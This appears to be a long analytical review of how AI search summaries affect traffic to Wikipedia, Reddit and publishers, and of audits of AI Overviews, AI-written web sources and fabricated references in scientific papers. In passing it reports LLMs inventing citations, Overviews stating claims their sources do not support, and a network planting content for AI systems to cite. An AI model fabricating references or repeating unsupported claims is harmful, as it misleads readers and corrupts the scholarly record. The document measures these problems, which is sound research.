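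The draft also reported a 3.5% fall using a proportional model, but only as a check on the main result. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan preferred absolute numbers partly because publishers' income depends on total views. That is a good reason to report the loss as a number of visits, but not to expect a popular article and an obscure one to lose the same number of readers over a summer.

The draft also reported that articles on culture lost the most views, 19.6%, and those on science and technology the least, 7.4%. Villa found roughly the reverse ranking over a longer period. However, the draft's percentages are before-and-after falls in English views, not adjusted for changes in the other languages, so they are weak evidence of which subjects Overviews affected most.

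A result that holds across several reasonable comparisons is much better grounds for action than a single precise estimate, which can look far more certain than it is. The draft's standard error implies a 95% interval of about 13% to 17%, far above the later result of 5%. Such intervals account for chance variation in the data but not for the choice of model or comparison group. In the later version, a comparison with Japanese that uses search visits and a proportional model gives a fall of 16.5% up to July 2024. English and Japanese search visits had followed similar trends in the five months before the launch, so the standard test gave no reason to reject this comparison either.

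### Reconciling the 40% and 5% figures

The browser experiment measured the loss on searches with an Overview, while the Wikipedia study measured it across all search visits from every country. Comparing the two results requires scaling down the experiment's 39.8% in proportion to the share of Wikipedia's visits that Overviews could affect.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give the other figures needed: about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, Google has about 90% of the search market, and about 18% of Google searches show an Overview. The expected loss is then

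0.40 × 0.90 × 0.18 × 0.398 = 2.6%

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The US supplies the same share of Wikipedia's search visits as of its total traffic.
- Google's worldwide market share also applies to Americans looking for Wikipedia articles.
- Overviews appeared on 18% of the searches that lead to Wikipedia. The figure is for all searches and comes from 2025, not 2024.
- Searches with and without an Overview would otherwise have sent Wikipedia equally many readers.
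- Overviews in 2024 reduced clicks to Wikipedia, on phones as well as computers, as much as they reduced desktop clicks to all websites in 2026.
- Nobody outside the US saw Overviews, and nobody searched more or less because of them.

The third assumption is probably too low for Wikipedia, because people mostly go there for information and Overviews appear most often on searches for information. UCLA Anderson Review reports that they appear on 57.9% of searches phrased as questions. The last assumption is also wrong for part of the period, since Google brought Overviews to the UK, India and four other countries in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries in October. The next table changes only these two inputs. The 60% figure is only an illustration of wider exposure.

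| Share of search visits from countries with Overviews | Share of searches with an Overview | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 24% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 36% | 5.2% |

The two studies are therefore compatible if Overviews appeared on roughly a quarter to a third of the searches that lead to Wikipedia. This doesn't confirm either result, because the inputs are uncertain enough to be consistent with any figure from about 2% to 8%.

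The larger estimates are harder to explain. With 40% of visits exposed, the loss could be at most about 14%, even if every Google search showed an Overview. The Japanese comparison gives a loss of 16.5% for months when Google offered Overviews only in the US. The February draft's 15% also exceeds this limit, although it includes visits that never went through a search engine. Either Overviews hurt Wikipedia much more than the average website, or something else lowered English traffic relative to the other languages.

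### Reddit's growth after Overviews

Reddit is a network of discussion forums, some of them for adult material. Google lists the adult forums in its ordinary results but bars sexually explicit content from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) uses this rule to compare 70,683 general forums that Overviews can cite with 34,329 adult forums that they can't. It tracks comments from January 2024 to July 2025 and treats August 15, 2024, when Google first expanded Overviews internationally, as the starting point for Overviews.

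Relative to the adult forums, daily comments in the general forums rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the growth came from more people joining in rather than from regulars writing more. Zhang and colleagues then had an LLM sort the forums by whether readers could get most of the value from the posts alone, as with sports scores, or needed the discussion, as with personal advice. The discussion-based forums gained 2.3 times as many comments as the fact-based ones. The researchers argue that a summary can give readers the facts they need but can't replace a discussion, and instead draws people to it. This would explain why Reddit gained while Wikipedia lost.

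Even the fact-based forums gained, though, so the argument doesn't fully explain the results. A change in Google's rankings might explain them. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google also updated its main search algorithm in August 2024. Zhang and colleagues checked for false effects at three earlier events, including an algorithm update in March, but those checks can't rule out an effect from the August update. If that update promoted general forums more than adult ones, the study's estimate of the effect of Overviews would include the resulting gain.

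More than a quarter of the measured increase comes from a fall in comments on the adult forums, from 32.3 to 28.8 a day. Zhang and colleagues argue that new US age-verification laws can't explain this fall because the laws don't apply to Reddit. They also calculate that the effect on comments would lose statistical significance if the two groups' trends had diverged for other reasons by more than 30% of the largest divergence before the launch, which is a fairly small margin. As in the Wikipedia draft, the 12.0% compares absolute numbers, and the size of the effect depends on that choice. In percentages, comments rose by 8.7% in the general forums and fell by 10.7% in the adult ones, a relative gain of about 22%.

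Most of the gain disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. The estimated increase fell from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5 in discussion-based forums, and from almost 8 to about 5 in fact-based forums. By November 2025, the overall effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues think that people who could ask Google follow-up questions had less need to ask them on Reddit.

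People in Agarwal and Sen's third group, who were in AI Mode, also clicked through to outside websites less often, at 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.53 for those who saw normal pages. However, many of the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed are not a fair sample. Even those who stayed rated their satisfaction with search more than a point lower on a five-point scale than people with normal pages did.

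### Google's case that traffic is stable

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in August 2025 that the volume of clicks to websites remained "relatively stable". She has also said that the clicks that follow an AI Overview are "higher-quality" and come from people who stay longer and are more ready to buy.

Agarwal and Sen's results contradict part of the claim about quality. Their extension recorded whether people used the back button to return to the search results, whether they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. If Overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, the remaining visits should have scored better on these measures, but none of the three differed between the groups. The experiment didn't test whether people were more ready to buy.

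The claim about volume could be true even if Overviews reduce traffic, because total clicks also depend on the number of searches, which may be growing for other reasons. Over two weeks, people with Overviews made about 51 clicks to outside websites, and people without them made about 60. If all of Google's users behaved like this, searches would have to grow by about 18% to keep total clicks level. Overviews could cause some of that growth by making search more convenient. The experiment found no clear change in the number of searches, but the estimate was imprecise. People with Overviews made about 98 searches, and people without them made about five fewer, with a 95% interval from 22 fewer to 12 more.

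Some kinds of website can also lose visits while the total stays stable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers by the trade association Digital Content Next. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, their median traffic from Google search was 10% lower than a year earlier. Overviews may not account for the whole decline. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the marketing agency Seer Interactive found a 41% fall in clicks in a year even on searches without an Overview, for unclear reasons.

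Search traffic is a better measure of how AI Overviews affect newspapers than total traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* found that total visits to newspaper websites were already falling before May 2024, mainly because fewer people went to them directly, while visits from search engines were broadly stable until then. Comparing a newspaper's total traffic in 2023 and 2025 would therefore attribute to Overviews some losses that had other causes.

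Repeating the browser experiment would track the effect of Overviews better than any traffic total, and it wouldn't need many people. Agarwal and Sen (2026) calculated when they registered their plans for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. If Overviews spread to 80% of searches and had the same effect on each, the loss of clicks across all searches would rise from 19% to about 32%.

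### From lost visits to lost content

None of these studies shows that lost visits have reduced the supply or quality of content. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not estimate the effect on Wikipedia's editing. Zhang and colleagues looked at new Reddit posts as well as comments but found no clear result. Agarwal and Sen followed readers for two weeks, which would be too short to see publishers respond.

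The best evidence that losing visitors reduces contributions predates generative AI. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2011 study of Chinese Wikipedia, which found that contributors who could still reach the site wrote less after the Chinese government blocked it. But the block removed a large part of the community at once, including fellow editors. A 5% loss of search visits, mostly from people looking something up, may have a much weaker effect.

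News publishers have a more direct reason to cut back, because they lose income when they lose visitors. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. However, about two thirds of that period came before Overviews launched in the US, and the size of the staff cut does not measure how much original reporting was lost.

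New rules in the UK may not provide a good test of how AI search summaries affect visits to websites. In June 2026, the country's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and gave it up to nine months to comply. Researchers could then compare publishers that opt out with those that don't. But as Agarwal and Sen point out, a website that opts out may still appear below an AI Overview based on other sources, so it may not regain its lost visits.

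Wikipedia offers a better test because its edit histories are public. Researchers could repeat the comparison of English, German and French articles, measuring edits and first-time editors. They would need a long record, since articles can take years to deteriorate after recruitment falls. The effect might also be hard to detect, because if recruitment fell in proportion to search visits, English Wikipedia would gain only about 5% fewer new editors, whereas new accounts across all Wikimedia projects fell 29% between 2021 and 2025.

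## Audits of search results and AI answers

Researchers use audits to measure the quality of what search engines and chatbots show people, while traffic figures measure whether people still reach websites. Audits published in 2026 found unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews and AI-written pages among the sources that chatbots cite. These audits can't yet show a trend since ChatGPT's release, because nobody has run a fixed public set of queries continuously since before then.

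### How an audit works

An auditor chooses a set of queries, submits them automatically, and saves the results and the pages they link to. The auditor then scores the sources on qualities such as credibility or signs of AI text, and checks whether they support the claims in any AI answer. Repeating the queries later shows what has changed.

An audit's choice of queries can affect its results more than anything the search engine does. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found Overviews on 13.7% of queries in March and April 2026, while Agarwal and Sen's volunteers had triggered them on about 41% of their searches that January. The difference probably comes from the queries rather than from Google cutting Overviews by two thirds in two months. The volunteers typed whatever they wanted to know, whereas the audit took 55,393 queries from Google's daily lists of trending searches, and half of those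 were about sport.

Overviews also appeared more often on queries phrased as questions (64.7%) than on other queries (9.5%). Questions made up less than 8% of the audit's queries. If they had made up a third, the overall rate would have been about 28%, with no change in Google's behaviour. Rates also differed by subject, from 7.5% for politics to 26.6% for health and 46.1% for hobbies.

Trending searches are poorly suited to measuring change over time because they follow the news. On April 2, when NASA launched Artemis II, the rate reached 32.1%. A fixed list of queries avoids this problem but goes out of date as people's interests change. An auditor can run both, using the fixed list to measure change and the trending searches to check that the list still resembles what people search for.

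### Sources and claims in AI Overviews

The same audit scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, using a published scale that combines ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The pages that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page of ordinary results.

This advantage depends on how far down the page a reader looks. The first pages in the audit had about 32 links each, and half of those links went to social media and video platforms. Overviews cited such platforms 14% of the time. The next table compares the two sets of sources within each query.

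| First-page links counted | Average score of those links | Average score of the Overview's sources |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| All | 0.618 | 0.728 |

Overviews therefore give slightly less credible sources to people who would have opened one of the top three results, and more credible ones to people who would have scrolled further. The scale also leaves out 40% of the pages that Overviews cited and half of the first-page links.

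Aral, Li and Zuo had earlier concluded the opposite, that Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search. They used a different credibility rating, but Overviews still scored higher than ordinary search under that rating in the 2026 audit. The disagreement may instead come from their use of fixed benchmark questions and earlier data.

Overviews also cite many websites that aren't among Google's top results. On average, 48% of the sites an Overview cited appeared in the first ten results, and about 30% appeared nowhere on the first page. The sites missing from the first page were slightly more credible than the others, so a low overlap isn't a sign of poor sources. Because the sources differ, though, an audit of ordinary results can't replace an audit of AI answers.

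To check the answers themselves, the researchers had an LLM split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Two people checked 100 of the LLM's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The 11% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers couldn't read posts and videos on social media, so they counted a claim as unsupported if its only source was there. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cited social media was in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

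The audit measures how faithfully Overviews represent their sources, not how accurate they are. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, though it makes the answer harder to check, and a supported claim can be false if the cited page is wrong. The researchers found little relationship between how credible an Overview's sources were and how faithfully it represented them.

### AI-written pages in chatbot answers and search results

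In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested whether AI systems cite AI-written pages. They took 712 questions about health, politics and the environment that real users had asked other AI systems, and put them to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search. The four chatbots cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted text from 73% of them. Pangram's detector classified about 16% of those texts as AI-written.

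AI-written pages made up about 28% of Copilot's sources, 15% of Gemini's, 9% of Perplexity's and 7% of ChatGPT's. Because of these differences, an average across chatbots could rise just because an auditor added one or because Copilot started to cite more pages. The paper names the environment as the topic with the highest proportion of AI-written sources, but in its own figures, health has the highest proportion (16.3%, against 13.3% for the environment) and the environment has only the largest number.

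The true share may be higher than 16%. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited and wrongly flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%. But some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, in which case the detector's true miss rate was below 31%.

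Neither figure shows that chatbots prefer AI text. Estimates of the share of web text that is AI-written range from 10% to 50%, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't put the same questions to an ordinary search engine for comparison. They also didn't test whether the AI-written pages were less accurate. Some were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, where researchers may have used an LLM only to polish their English.

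*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for AI text in ordinary search results, counting websites instead of pages. The researchers scored 15 pages from each site with the Binoculars detector and classified the site as machine-dominated if the scores resembled those of sites they had filled with LLM text. Combining pages makes up for much of Binoculars' weakness on single web pages. The method wrongly flagged 0.12% of sites from 2014 and missed about 2% of test sites built with older LLMs.

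Between February and August 2025, researchers submitted 10,000 how-to queries to Bing, using titles from wikiHow. Of the 18,169 sites with enough text to classify, 13.6% were machine-dominated. For 44% of queries, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site.

One result in ten is enough to count toward that 44%, so the figure sounds more alarming than it is. The 2,470 machine-dominated sites appeared about six times each, or about 15,000 times among roughly 200,000 results. That is about 7.5% of the results, although the true share is higher if any unclassified sites were also machine-dominated. Bing ranked the machine-dominated sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

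Two thirds of the machine-dominated sites in Bing's results had existed before 2023. Some had switched from human writing to LLM text, and others were abandoned domains with new content. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Credibility scores for whole websites may not reflect this kind of change, because a site can keep its old score after the people who earned it have left.

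The method from He and Govindan has already started to fail as an indicator. It missed all 67 sites they made in September 2026 with Wix's AI website builder, and every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. In their sample from Common Crawl, the machine-dominated share of new sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025, then fell to 20.9% in early 2026. The fall probably means the method is missing more AI text, not that people are building fewer AI-written sites. Pangram's commercial detector caught the new Wix pages, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

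### How answers can stay accurate as sources become less diverse

Audits can't control how much AI text a search engine has to choose from. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment at the search company Naver that controlled this amount. The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and saved ten pages that Google returned for each. They then had a small LLM, GPT-5-nano, write 20 articles per question in the style of a website trying to rank highly. Each article combined material from a random selection of the ten pages.

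The researchers added the AI articles one at a time, raising the AI share of each question's document pool from zero to 67%. After each addition, a ranking system selected the top ten documents and an LLM used them to answer the question. They tried two rankers: BM25, a standard formula that matches words in the query with words in the document, and an LLM that judged relevance.

| AI share of pool | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, LLM ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, LLM ranker |
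|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

AI articles always made up a larger share of the top ten results than of the pool. By the end, only about two of the top ten were original pages, compared with the three or four expected from random selection. Accuracy barely changed, and with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move it by one or two percentage points.

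Accuracy held up because the AI articles were rewrites of the original pages and were correct more often, at 67% compared with 52% for the originals. Suppose ten pages give the year when a festival began, and six are right. For each article, an LLM picks three pages at random and repeats the date that most of them give. Its articles will be right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for the pages it copied. If only four of the ten pages were right, that figure would fall to 33%. Either way, 20 such articles add no evidence to the original ten pages, but they push those pages down the results and make the majority's date look better confirmed than it is.

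The loss of diversity is therefore dangerous mainly where the common view is wrong, or where something has changed and only one reporter has noticed. The experiment couldn't measure either danger because its questions had settled answers that most people would expect to find online. Yu and colleagues also inferred the loss of diversity from the AI share instead of counting independent sources. Part of AI's advantage in the rankings may be deserved, since its articles were more often correct. The "original" pages came from a live Google search, so some may already have been AI-written.

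In a second experiment, the researchers generated the AI articles without the original pages and deliberately replaced facts with plausible errors. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they took up 19% of the top ten results with BM25, and the LLM ranker excluded almost all of them. Accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6% because the LLM that wrote the answers hardly ever cited the false articles. In both experiments, the AI share of the top results changed much more than the accuracy of the answers.

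### Search spam before and after ChatGPT

Poor search results predate LLMs. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They ran the searches in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

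Pages with affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission on sales, made up 29% of Startpage's results and 42% of Bing's, but only 2.4% of a large collection of popular web pages. Part of the gap comes from the queries, since product searches naturally lead to product reviews. When a simple BM25 search was run on that collection, 18% of the results had affiliate links. Pages that the commercial engines ranked higher had more affiliate links on average, and their vocabulary was more repetitive.

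Google's ranking updates removed several spam sites, but affiliate pages slowly regained their positions between updates. Over the year, affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat, while vocabulary became more repetitive in all three search engines. The researchers suspected that some of the pages were AI-generated but didn't run a detector. Formulaic reviews were already a thriving business before 2023, so researchers who began an audit that year and found many of them could easily have blamed chatbots.

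Later studies used different queries and measures. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compared Google, Bing and Apple on more than 1,000 searches for coding advice, all in October 2023. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated its searches and found that only 36% of the pages Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still there in March 2024. Several major ranking updates during that study hardly changed the average quality of the websites. The Bing results from He and Govindan cover how-to searches in 2025. A single series combining these studies would mostly reflect the differences between coding, product and how-to queries.

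### Ranking changes and blocked measurements

Even with a fixed set of queries, results would change for reasons unrelated to AI text. Google's public log lists seven core or spam updates to its rankings between August 2025 and August 2026, including two during the 40-day audit of AI Overviews. If AI spam follows the same pattern as affiliate spam, an audit just after an update would find less of it than one a few months later. Collecting results every two weeks, as Bevendorff and colleagues did, makes such swings visible.

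Google has also made its results harder to collect. PPC Land reports that Google withdrew an option to show 100 results on one page in September 2025, so collecting 100 results now takes ten requests. In August 2026, Google replaced the web addresses in its results with coded links that pass through its own servers. One tracking company estimates that following every link in five pages of results takes 500 to 1,000 requests. Google said only that it was protecting its services from abuse.

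Since September 2026, some automated collectors have been getting false results. *Poisoned Google SERPs*, a study by the rank-tracking company Nozzle, reports that Google has been sending such companies normal-looking pages with the real results swapped for others. Nozzle found swapped results on 22.6% of 29.9 million pages, with a peak of 43.5% on September 30. The scale is uncertain. Only days earlier, *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) had reported 8%, also from Nozzle. Ahrefs, a competitor, put the figure at 5% to 20%, depending on who supplied the data, in *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026). *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (Montti, 2026) connects the swaps with Google's efforts to stop rivals from training AI models on its systems' output.

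The 2026 audit of AI Overviews ended months before these reports, but repeating it now could give badly misleading results. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the pages in Google's real results and 20% of the pages swapped in for them. If a fifth of the collected pages were swapped in, the audit would find an AI share of 12%, and the increase would look like pollution. Results recorded in volunteers' own browsers, as with Agarwal and Sen's extension, should be less affected because they come from people's ordinary searches. Volunteers could also run a fixed list of queries by hand to check the automated collection.

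### Search measures that could give early warning

**The AI share of top search results** is the best candidate for a leading indicator. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it rose long before accuracy fell, which would leave a search engine time to change its rankings. A baseline may also exist, because Bevendorff and colleagues published their data and archived the pages they found, some from before ChatGPT's release. Researchers could rerun the 7,392 queries today and check the old and new pages with the same up-to-date detector.

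The top ten results for those queries would give almost 74,000 pages. Even if repeated sites reduced the effective sample to a tenth of that, researchers could measure a share of 8% to within about 0.6 percentage points. However, product reviews are more commercial than most of the web, so a panel for early warning would also need questions about health, news and science, for which it would have no baseline from 2022.

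**Source diversity** should also fall before accuracy does. It is a more direct measure of the harm than the AI share, because an AI-written page with its own reporting still adds new information. But counting websites is a poor way to measure diversity. AI Overviews look more diverse than ordinary results by that count, since their five most-cited sites account for 20% of citations, while the top five account for 47% of first-page links. He and Govindan found 18 machine-dominated sites, with more than 290,000 posts between them, that shared one advertising account. *GEOHunter* (2026) studies a network that places content for AI systems to find and cite, which can influence an answer even if no one reads the original page. None of these audits grouped pages that share an owner or repeat the same material, which auditors would need to do before counting independent sources.

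**The rate of unsupported claims** is less useful for early warning, because readers have already seen the claims by the time an auditor counts them. It also depends heavily on the AI model. If Google improved the model behind Overviews, the rate could halve even as the cited pages got worse, since an answer can accurately repeat a bad source. The rate is still worth tracking as a measure of damage, particularly for health questions, where the audit found that the cited pages failed to support about 5% of claims, roughly half the overall rate.

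## Audits of references in scientific papers

A reference in a scientific paper is easier to audit than a claim in an AI answer, because the cited work either exists or it doesn't. Two large audits from May 2026 found a steep rise in fabricated references starting around mid-2024, but their estimates of how common these were by late 2025 differ by a factor of about 20. LLMs are probably the main cause. Better software could remove fabricated references without getting authors to read what they cite.

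### Why references make a good signal

A fabricated reference makes a paper harder to check, which is one of the forms of erosion defined at the start. Researchers can count such references without deciding who or what wrote the text. They can also still build a baseline from the reference lists of papers published before November 2022.

Fake references look convincing. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session mental health treatment. The listed authors are real and have published together, the volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) begins like others from the same journal.

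It is hard to prove that a cited work doesn't exist, because databases omit many theses, reports and regional journals, and software can misread the reference. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. İlter revised that figure to 0.14% in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The first audit had read the references from PDFs, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text that followed and fragments of tables looked like references. None of the 939 citations it flagged was a fabricated reference. İlter then read the papers' source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, nine of them in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations.

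### Topaz's audit of biomedical papers

*Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), audited 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, the researchers kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical papers.

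Their software compared each reference with the record its identifier pointed to. When the two differed, filters and an LLM excluded mismatches caused by formatting errors or shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 from January 1 to February 18, 2026.

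Three reviewers checked 500 of the software's results and put its precision at 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not. These false positives, about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, probably make the growth look too small. The measured rate rose roughly 13-fold, from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. If false positives occurred at a constant rate per paper, the true rate rose about 20-fold, from about 2.5 to 49.8.

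The audit has no baseline from before ChatGPT, but 2023 is a rough substitute. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) quotes the letter's estimate of 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so many papers published in early 2023 were submitted before ChatGPT was available.

### Zhao's audit of four collections

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, starting in 2020. The papers came from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, SSRN (which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities), and a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central. The researchers checked only whether a work with the cited title exists, in four steps:

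1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of papers, which matched 95.1% of references.
2. An LLM removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found the work or if several other papers cited the same title.

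Such a search always misses some real works. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues use that level as their baseline and count only the excess above it as fabricated.

| Collection | Excess in August 2025 | Equivalent to | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 1 in 260 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 1 in 480 | 478 |
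| SSRN | 1.91% | 1 in 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 1 in 370 | 8,140 |

Assuming these trends lasted until December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

That total is less reliable than the rates, because the last two monthly numbers may be in the wrong order. If SSRN's 26.8 million references cover the same months as arXiv's, SSRN has about 390,000 references a month, and 1.91% of that is roughly 7,500, not the reported 767. The PubMed Central sample has about 280,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is about 760. If the researchers swapped the two numbers, their total includes only the sampled tenth of PubMed Central, and a total that included the full archive would be nearer 225,000.

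### Why the two audits disagree

Topaz and colleagues found one fabricated reference in every 24,000 they checked in PubMed Central. Zhao's team reported a rate of one in 370 for the same archive, about 65 times as high.

The audits cover different periods, which explains part of the gap. Topaz's figure is an average over more than three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare. The papers had about 39 checked references each, so the late 2025 rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about one reference in 7,700. Zhao's rate is still 21 times as high.

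Topaz excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which could explain the rest. A fabricated work has no identifier of its own, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that authors rarely supply these identifiers. In the reader's view, publishers or the archive add most of them with matching software, which sometimes attaches a real paper's identifier to a fake reference. If so, the 23% of references that Topaz left out would include the fakes that the software couldn't match. The same reader found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references that listed both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors.

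At Zhao's rate, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,370 fabricated references. Topaz found 51 among references with identifiers, so the other 1,320 would have to be among the roughly 115,000 references without identifiers. About 1.1% of those would then be fabricated, which is believable.

Topaz and colleagues also didn't test their software's sensitivity. Low sensitivity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the software would have to miss about 95% of the fakes it examined, but it could explain part of the gap. İlter's automated search flagged only five of the 13 fabrications as likely fakes, because the titles of the other eight resembled those of real papers.

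Zhao's rate could also be too high. The method assumes that the share of real but unmatchable works stayed constant after 2022. If authors started citing more company reports, very recent preprints or journals that databases don't cover, the method would count the increase as fabrication. A rise of 0.27 percentage points in that share would account for the whole PubMed Central result. Zhao and colleagues report that their estimates held up in other versions of the analysis. But İlter found a rate of 0.14% in arXiv survey papers about LLMs from late 2025, well below Zhao's 0.39% for arXiv, even though such surveys should be a likely place for fakes. This is weak evidence against the higher rate, because 11 of the 13 fabrications İlter found were in two papers, and another sample of 50 papers could easily give a different rate.

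Topaz's rate therefore probably far understates the share of all references that are fabricated, while Zhao's may be a few times too high. Hand-checking 2,000 randomly chosen late-2025 references without PubMed identifiers would greatly reduce this uncertainty. If Zhao's rate is right, about 23 of them should be fabricated.

### Smaller audits with manual checks

A check by *Nature* journalists Naddaf and Quill gives a result between the two. They worked with Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

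The 65 publications are 1.6% of the sample, more than seven times Topaz's share for the same year. If they are typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. The true share is probably higher, because the software found some risk in a few hundred more publications that the journalists didn't check. If each publication had 50 references and each affected one had one or two fakes, between one in 3,100 and one in 1,500 references would be fake. Both rates are several times higher than Topaz's for 2025 and several times lower than Zhao's.

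Fabricated references are similarly common in papers at computer science conferences, and they are increasing quickly. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and found 20 with fabricated references in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP, the last of these conferences in 2025, 3.7% of papers had at least one fabricated reference. These figures are minimums because the study mainly checked references to papers from these conferences or arXiv.

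In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) counted 3 fabricated references in papers at a leading computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. They counted only references with details they could prove false, such as invented titles or impossible page numbers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

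| Papers | Share with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 2023 | 0.04% |
| PubMed Central, 2025 | 0.22% |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Three language technology conferences, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Three language technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% |
| Computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |

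The levels in the table aren't directly comparable because each team defined and searched for fake references differently. Where one team measured the same source twice, the share of fakes rose at least sixfold within two years.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

Zhao's data are strong evidence that something changed after 2022. The share of unmatched references stayed roughly level for almost three years before it began to rise in 2023, and it rose fastest from mid-2024.

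Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the time journals take to publish. But a paper submitted in early 2023 would have appeared within the year, and Zhao found the same late rise on preprint servers, where papers don't wait for journal review. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI tools that search the web and add citations automatically became common around the time of the rise. Authors may also have let chatbots polish their prose for a year or more before trusting them with references, but nobody has tested either explanation.

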